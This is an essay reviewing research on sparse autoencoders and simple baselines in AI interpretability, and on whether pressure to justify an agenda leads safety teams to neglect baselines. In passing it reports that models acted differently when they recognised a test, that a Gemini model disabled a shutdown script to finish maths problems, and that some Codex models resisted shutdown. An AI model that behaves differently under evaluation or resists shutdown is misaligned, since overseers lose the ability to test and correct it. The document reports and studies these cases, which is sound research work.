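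The effort involved doesn't explain the delay well, because the two researchers had already trained the logistic regression and running it over more text takes little compute. Ignorance played some part, since their supervisor suggested the comparison. Their account doesn't mention publication or jobs, so the pressure they describe is attachment to an idea, and changing what conferences reward might not remove it. The account is also two people's recollection, and it doesn't show how long they would have searched for a baseline if the first results had gone against SAEs.

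In this case, researchers did eventually look for simple baselines. ICML accepted the resulting negative paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, perhaps because it overturned something popular.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a single task close to practical safety work, detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

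The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a probe with few features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

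This team gave the new method far more attention than the baseline. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they retrained some from scratch on chat data and gave others extra training on it, trying several variations. The extra training closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x. On the shifted prompts, these probes scored lower than probes on x, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the further-trained one, so the SAE was losing information that the task needed.

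The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues had allowed for this by counting it as a success if SAEs came close while working in a noticeably different way. They also report using SAEs to clean the data. Inspecting the features showed that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, a difference a probe could have exploited. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe as well, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

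The team then deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, saying that its own probing results would not have justified this without similar findings elsewhere. The studies overlap, though, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind report and the 113-dataset paper. Both studies also relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection the DeepMind team had built, so a flaw in it would affect both. But people who test their own tools have an incentive to make them look good, so a negative result from them is more convincing than one from a rival.

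### Steering and AxBench

Researchers also use SAEs to steer a model, adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, hoping to push it towards that concept. In *AxBench* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAE steering with other ways of controlling a model, and also compared methods for detecting concepts in text. They took 500 concepts for each setting from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have favoured SAEs, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept.

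For steering, another language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The results below are averages over two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
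| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, the new method in AxBench | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it best. SAEs did worse than most of the simple methods at detection but steered better than the linear probe, so the ranking depends on the task. Wu and colleagues had their own method to promote, but they included a baseline that beat it by a wide margin at steering, and they reported this in their abstract. By contrast, McGreivy and Hakim found that some abstracts mention only a weaker baseline.

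Choosing the SAE feature with the training examples, instead of by its published label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' failure. Automatically written labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Counting words did nearly as well as the better SAE method, which suggests that the generated examples were fairly easy to tell apart.

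Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active in most posts tagged "baseball" and few others gets the label "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 forums and chose a steering strength separately for each. SAE steering then scored close to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute, which had scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. It was still worse than prompting.

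This is the best recent result for SAEs in steering, and it shows that the SAE scores Wu and colleagues reported depended as much on the published labels as on the SAEs. But the comparison with LoRA has a familiar weakness, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it had been measured on different concepts. Prompting scored higher when they reran it with their own simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the concepts that matched a feature well, but somebody who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good feature for it. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for every concept, so better labels probably account for more of the gain than better tuning does.

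### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained SAE clearly beats one whose main parts are random. Passing this test should be much easier than beating another method on a downstream task.

They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the features and built each example from about 20 of them, so a perfect SAE would recover all 3,200. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, largely the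 most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while the others still recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore score well on explained variance, the usual internal measure, while missing nearly all the true features.

The tests on real language models used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps the directions d at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. The frozen encoder does the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. The soft-frozen decoder trains each direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The headline figures compare a baseline with a fully trained SAE on four standard measures.

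| Measure | Baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The reconstruction figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size used for one of the models, a random direction has almost no similarity to any particular concept, but after turning that far towards one it can reach a similarity of about 0.6.

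The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures and explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. Freezing the decoder lowered the editing score to about 0.6, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of the features got a label accuracy above 0.7. On probing, however, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in one setting, at 0.70. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will match a concept by luck, so probing scores alone are weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the SAEs themselves. They had to invent a baseline that any earlier SAE researcher could have run, since training each model took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

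### Whether the tests were fair to SAEs

A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that an SAE might lose to an ordinary probe even if it reconstructed the activations perfectly and had a clear feature for every concept in the model. The experiments used the same layer for every task, and the model might represent a given concept at a different layer. The model might also not represent the concept as a direction at any layer, or the concept might be a mixture of many simpler ones, while an SAE probe can use only a limited number of features. In all three cases, the reader's argument goes, an ordinary probe could do better by combining many weak clues, because it is trained to find the concept the researcher chose, whereas the SAE describes what is in the model.

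Smith and colleagues had similar doubts about their own experiment. In hindsight, they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

A commenter on the post replied that choosing one layer for every task does favour ordinary probes, but probably not by much. AxBench supports this to some extent, since SAE features with the published labels lost to linear probes at detection in all four layers it tested. The reply to the larger point was that it is correct but counts against SAEs. Someone who wants SAEs only to discover features without labels can largely ignore the probing results. But if SAEs capture the model's own concepts and miss the ones people need, they are much less useful in practice.

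Kantamneni and colleagues chose scarce and noisy data, and Smith and colleagues chose shifted data, because both groups thought SAEs would win there. The objection also doesn't justify the earlier claims that SAE probes were better. Those claims concerned the same kind of task, and they failed because the baselines were too weak.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, and that SAEs are most useful when nobody does, for example when auditors look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's output. It cites recent successes of this kind. SAEs have also had a few successes with known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and did better than the baselines, with little labelled data.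 Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived, partly because the concepts are simple ones that an SAE easily captures.

The episode with the full stops showed that discovery needs baselines too, but SAEs may take less effort than the baselines there. Subhash and Josh say that finding faults in datasets was considerably easier with SAEs, because public tools already provide labelled features to browse. Their logistic regression trick also shows only the strongest pattern in a dataset, so it might miss a fault that ranks second or third. They suggest a benchmark in which people do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, and think that SAEs might do best on it.

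## What safety researchers say about the pressure to justify an agenda

An author whose new classifier performs worse than a tuned old one loses a paper, but can start on another subject the next month. A safety team may lose more, because it may have raised money and hired people for a single research agenda, a continuing programme of work built around one approach to making AI safe. If a simple baseline works just as well, the team has a weaker case for its next grant and may struggle to explain why it exists. McGreivy and Hakim suspected something similar in scientific machine learning, where careers depend on the presumption that the whole approach is useful.

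Pressure to justify an agenda may lead safety teams to neglect baselines, but this is only a hypothesis, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Safety researchers want to prevent harm, so they should welcome a simple method that works. A simple probe that catches dangerous requests makes a model safer whoever invented it, whereas a nearest-neighbour method that beats a new recommender network doesn't help the network's inventors. If the hypothesis is right, we would expect teams to delay comparing their methods with simpler ones from outside their agenda, and most negative results about an agenda to come from people who don't work on it.

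Researchers' statements about their own motives are only weak evidence of whether pressure to justify an agenda leads them to neglect baselines, because few people would admit, or even notice, that they had avoided a baseline to protect a grant. The most detailed statements come from interpretability, the study of how models work internally, where simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders in early 2025.

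### What a strong baseline counts against

Smith and colleagues reported in March 2025 that a linear probe beat their SAEs at detecting harmful requests. Sam Marks of Anthropic then debated the result with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind the report. Marks later copied the exchange from X to LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post.

Nanda argued that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been content with a narrow loss, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. His other reasons were that SAEs had failed at other tasks, that researchers kept finding new faults in them, and that their few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things nobody was looking for.

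Marks thought the experiment was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Like the reader who replied to Subhash and Josh, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not yield a better classifier. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That is a claim about interpretability in general, so its failure should lower people's opinion of the field.

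He said that two conclusions could follow when a simple method does well on a task for which an SAE had seemed the best tool. One is that the task was easier than it looked, so the SAE's success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability of any kind beats simple methods on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on what the baseline was.

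| Task | Baseline that did well | What Marks mainly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a model's hidden goal, in an "auditing game" | Semantic search | Interpretability as a whole is less necessary |
| Finding faults in a dataset | Linear probe | Other interpretability techniques deserve some of the credit that SAEs got |
| Removing a gender bias from a classifier, with a method called SHIFT | Deleting gendered words | The task was easier than expected, so SHIFT is less likely to work on harder ones |

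In the auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, worked well for this. It doesn't look inside the model, so the lesson Marks drew was almost entirely that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. He had helped run the game, and the paper about it included the search baseline, so in this case the researchers themselves found and published the evidence that made their tools look less necessary.

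However, the baseline may have been unrealistically strong. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team pointed out that the players' dataset included the documents used to implant the goal, which were a small fraction of the data but obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, and the team doubted that this would work on a real model with a goal that nobody had implanted.

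SHIFT comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues argued that their SAE-based methods were useful for downstream tasks. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, using a classifier that had to tell nurses from professors. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. A person then read descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and switched off those that concerned gender. Finally, the researchers tested the classifier on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated.

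*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task was too simple to validate the method, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also removed the bias. In one test, a classifier trained on the biased data without those words got 92.7% right on the unbiased data. A classifier trained on unbiased data, which should have been close to the best possible, got 89%. The result comes from a single random seed, so the first classifier's lead may be luck, but the two are clearly comparable.

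The result made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated biases, but he kept his argument for it. He argued that SHIFT can be used by a team that knows its classifier relies on a bias but has no data that separates the bias from the intended signal, and he could name only one other technique that works without such data. He put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest in situations like this one. Another commenter doubted that such situations would arise in practice, because a team prepared to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into creating the missing data. This objection extends the argument for equal tuning from a single classifier to a whole approach.

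If the hypothesis is right, people should blame whatever they depend on least. Nanda's reading partly fits, since blaming SAEs spares his team's field, although his team had also invested heavily in SAEs. Marks's reading fits less well. He defended the idea behind his own method, but he also argued that strong baselines should damage the standing of interpretability as a whole, which is his field too. A third participant, who had worked on the probing experiments, wrote that they had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and now mostly did other work.

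The exchange also shows that a baseline's effect on an agenda depends on how people define the agenda. Marks counts a linear probe as a non-interpretability method if researchers use it only to classify and ignore the direction it learns. If a team counts probes as interpretability, a probe's win doesn't count against its agenda, so the team has no reason to avoid the comparison.

### Why a team stayed with its favourite method

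Nine months after the probing report, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would now work on problems it thought mattered for the safety of future AI and judge its progress by practical tests. The team explained the change and discussed at some length why it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

Part of the reason was that SAEs could be scored. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said the team had some mediocre measures of how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations, but each was a number it could try to improve. He doubted that he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors and would have progressed faster with practical tests. This resembles SOTA chasing in that improving a number felt like progress, but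 the researchers don't describe reviewers demanding a better reconstruction score.

The other reason was taste. Google DeepMind describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. This is novelty bias in researchers, whereas the essays on machine learning usually attribute it to reviewers. The announcement mentions incentives once, alongside researchers' personalities, as a reason curiosity-driven work is over-represented, but it doesn't say which incentives. If taste is the main cause, changing what funders or conferences reward would help only slowly, by changing what researchers learn to admire.

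Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gives two examples of simple methods working where it might once have used complex ones. The first is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference in the model's activations between a prompt suggesting a test and a prompt suggesting real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda's team reports that SAEs did no better than this single pair of prompts, although in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier. If the subtracted difference contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of being tested, the steering itself could have caused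 the misconduct. The team considers this unlikely but worth checking.

The second example is their own study of a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the team started with the simplest technique, reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the project. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques. Confusion doesn't explain every model's resistance, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

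The team draws a rule from such cases, which it calls method minimalism. Researchers should first try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and develop something new only when these fail. This rule is stricter about baselines than those of most conferences, but it doesn't ensure that baselines get as much effort as new methods. Google DeepMind suggests spending a few days on the simple methods, while a new method may take months. The new method then gets far more tuning than the baselines, as in any other paper, unless somebody returns to the baselines at the end.

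The team's distinction between two kinds of contribution leaves a second gap. A project that offers a new method must compare it with baselines, while a project that tries to understand a phenomenon mainly needs to make a prediction and test it, with baselines in a smaller role. This is reasonable, since a discovery about how a model works can be true whether or not it outperforms a baseline. But an author whose method loses to the baselines could present the same experiments as a contribution to understanding.

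The announcement also addresses the objection that the team may be changing course because it needs to prove itself useful to Google. The team answers that it has a lot of autonomy and sincerely thinks this is the best approach, and that people outside AI companies have made similar arguments. Employees could hardly have admitted this in public, so their denial is weak evidence by itself, but the support from outsiders is stronger evidence. Pressure from Google would also have pushed the team towards strong baselines, because a company gains nothing from an elaborate monitoring tool that a linear probe can match.

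The team then widened its definition of its own work. It had defined mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand the model. Its work now includes anything that uses the internals, even with no aim of understanding, and any attempt to understand a model, even from its text alone. Steering vectors, probes and reading a model's reasoning all qualify. This removes the threat that a strong baseline posed, because most of the baselines that beat SAEs are now things the team does. It also makes the agenda harder to refute, because the team's field succeeds whether a probe or an SAE performs better.

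### Proxy tasks as a new score to chase

The team recommends testing on proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and which should indicate progress on a problem with future ones. These are much the same as downstream tasks, except that each must connect to a longer-term safety goal. The team acknowledges that proxy tasks are open to Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives more carefully.

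Anthropic's audit shows a less obvious version of the problem. Lindsey's team steered the model, and it misbehaved more often. But according to Google DeepMind, searching for the steering vector that raised misbehaviour most would have been a mistake. The search could find vectors that themselves cause misbehaviour, and the audit would then no longer measure how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it. Scoring vectors by whether they removed the model's remarks about being tested was easier, but it wasn't sufficient either, because several vectors removed those remarks without increasing misbehaviour.

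Baselines can also be neglected when researchers use proxy tasks. A team that must beat prompting on some task gains from prompting badly, just as an author who must beat an old classifier gains from running it badly. The requirement makes the baseline harder to leave out but doesn't ensure that the team runs it well. The DeepMind proposal guards against this mostly by recommending that researchers hope the simple method works.

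One commenter rejected the approach more fundamentally, arguing that asking how a project will help within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. They also worried that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and for evidence meant to persuade politicians, although they thought the DeepMind approach considerably more principled than most of that work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. This disagreement matters for baselines because a researcher who expects a breakthrough in twenty years will not be much troubled if their method loses to a probe today, and nobody can tell in advance whether they are right to discount that result.

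A different defence of elaborate methods is that simple ones win only because today's models are simple. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement discussed prefilling, where a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This extracts secrets from current models very well, but smarter models may learn to recognise it. The commenter proposed checking this now by telling a model about prefilling, or training it to expect it, and then comparing prefilling with methods that read the model's internals. Without such a test, researchers can dismiss any baseline by claiming that their elaborate method will be needed later.

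Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, blamed the field's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around one of its leading researchers and said the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. Such a culture could lead to neglected baselines even without pressure to win grants, because junior researchers who defer to a respected figure may never ask for them. The commenter, however, had a stake in being proved right.

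### Defending a field by its usefulness

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, defended interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting that Anthropic and the company Goodfire organised in August 2025. He describes a field whose members are used to scepticism and dismissal, and notes that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He also credits interpretability with improvements to models, such as an image classifier that two researchers improved in 2013 after examining what its layers responded to.

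On safety, however, he thinks interpretability "has not really come close" to achieving its goal. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

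His two arguments use different standards. He counts informal, ad hoc analysis of networks as interpretability work when he credits the field with past improvements, but he doesn't count the same sort of analysis as a success for the field when he discusses GPT-4o. A supporter could therefore cite his essay to show that the field is productive, and a sceptic could cite it to show that the field has achieved little in safety. As in the dispute about linear probes, how well the field has done depends on what people count as part of it.

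Potts advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" at improving models and to diversify away from safety, partly so that it will meet fewer sceptics and recruit more talented people. This advice comes close to openly describing the pressure in the hypothesis. He doesn't suggest weakening baselines, and he is one of the researchers behind AxBench, which found that prompting steered models better than every interpretability method it tested. But a field that needs wins to recruit people has a reason to be generous about what it counts as a win. Diversifying would reduce that pressure, because losing one kind of comparison would matter less if people also valued the field for its contributions to linguistics or model design.

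In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They blame misaligned incentives for the field's current state. A paper can get accepted on the novelty of its method alone, they write, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. They contrast this with mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks.

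If they are right, interpretability helps separate the two pressures behind neglected baselines. The field favors novelty but puts little pressure on researchers to set record scores, and they have still neglected baselines by comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call grading on a curve. Novelty bias may therefore be enough on its own. The contrast is not clean, because SAE researchers did compete on reconstruction scores, and because success in explaining a model is harder to measure than success in classifying pictures. Orgad and colleagues also give no count of accepted papers to support their claim about reviewers. They do report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

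Their main remedy is to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary measures such as accuracy. For instance, a researcher who steers a model with an SAE to make it refuse harmful requests should check whether a well-chosen prompt or a little fine-tuning works better. They credit Stephen Casper, a longstanding critic of the field's standards, with the argument that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. They admit that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives.

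Comparing methods with prompting would expose those that offer nothing over a prompt. But if reviewers made the comparison a condition of acceptance, they would add the pressure to win that is now missing and give researchers a reason to write weak prompts for the baseline. A rule that only winning methods get published would also discourage reports like AxBench, whose own new method lost to prompting. Orgad and colleagues avoid the worst of this by saying that not all work must be immediately useful. They cite David Bau, who holds a similar position, as arguing for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

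### Teams that reported against themselves

The hypothesis that teams mostly protect their agendas does not predict several public cases. Smith and colleagues published negative results about the technique their team had spent a year on, using SAEs the team had built. Subhash and Josh described their own disappointment. The paper on the auditing game included a baseline that made its main tools look less necessary. If the hypothesis were right, we would expect outsiders to have found these baselines.

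The safety community also rewarded at least one of these reports. LessWrong promotes selected posts to its readers, and the person who promoted the post by Smith and colleagues gave its negative results as one reason. The other reasons were that the team explained how its strategy had changed in response and seemed to judge the size of that change well. So a team can gain standing, at least on a forum, by reporting that its method lost. This is a smaller reward than a conference paper, and Smith and colleagues had posted the work as short pieces partly because they didn't consider it a good fit for a paper.

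Nanda has described another reward for undramatic findings, the credibility they earn. He told Wiblin that he wants DeepMind's safety team to tell decision makers when an alarming demonstration is not really alarming, so that they will believe the team when something is. For example, he started the shutdown study thinking the danger might be real, and reported that the model was confused. This credibility is more useful to a team that advises the same executives every month than to an author who publishes one paper and moves on.

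These cases may be unrepresentative because, like published papers, they include only what researchers chose to make public. The commenter who had long doubted interpretability thanked Nanda for his announcement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Teams that drop an agenda without explanation, or that never run the baseline, leave no case to count.

In another case, a strong baseline went almost unnoticed. A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues recalled finding in 2023, during a training programme for safety researchers, that the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples works very well for classifying concepts and steering the model. The result appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, though the commenter thought in hindsight that it might have deserved its own. Two years later, AxBench found that this simple difference beat SAEs at both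 detection and steering. The baseline had been published, but nobody promoted it while many researchers were building SAEs.

Evidence from outside interpretability is thinner. Nanda suggested to Wiblin that the field of unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge, should be renamed knowledge suppression. A method may teach a model not to discuss a fact while the fact stays in the model, and someone with full control of the model can often undo this fairly easily. A test that only asks the model questions would miss the difference and, like a weak baseline, make the method look better than it is. Nanda didn't claim that researchers chose weak tests to protect the field, and as an outsider he would have had little basis for saying so.

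None of these people describes a grant that depended on the outcome of a comparison, and there is little evidence about funders. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability methods tested against harder baselines, acknowledge funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, including a grant for technical safety work. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving would renew a grant for a method that had performed worse than prompting.

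The people who reported against their own agendas also risked little by doing so. Nanda's team kept its jobs and moved to other projects, and Subhash and Josh began their project as a two-week sprint. The hypothesis applies most strongly to a small group with one grant for one method, and none of the reports discussed here came from such a group. Its members would have the most to lose from a tuned baseline and perhaps the least time to run one, so if they skipped it, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was pressure or a lack of resources. A funder could test this by paying for the baseline in advance and promising to renew the grant whichever method won.
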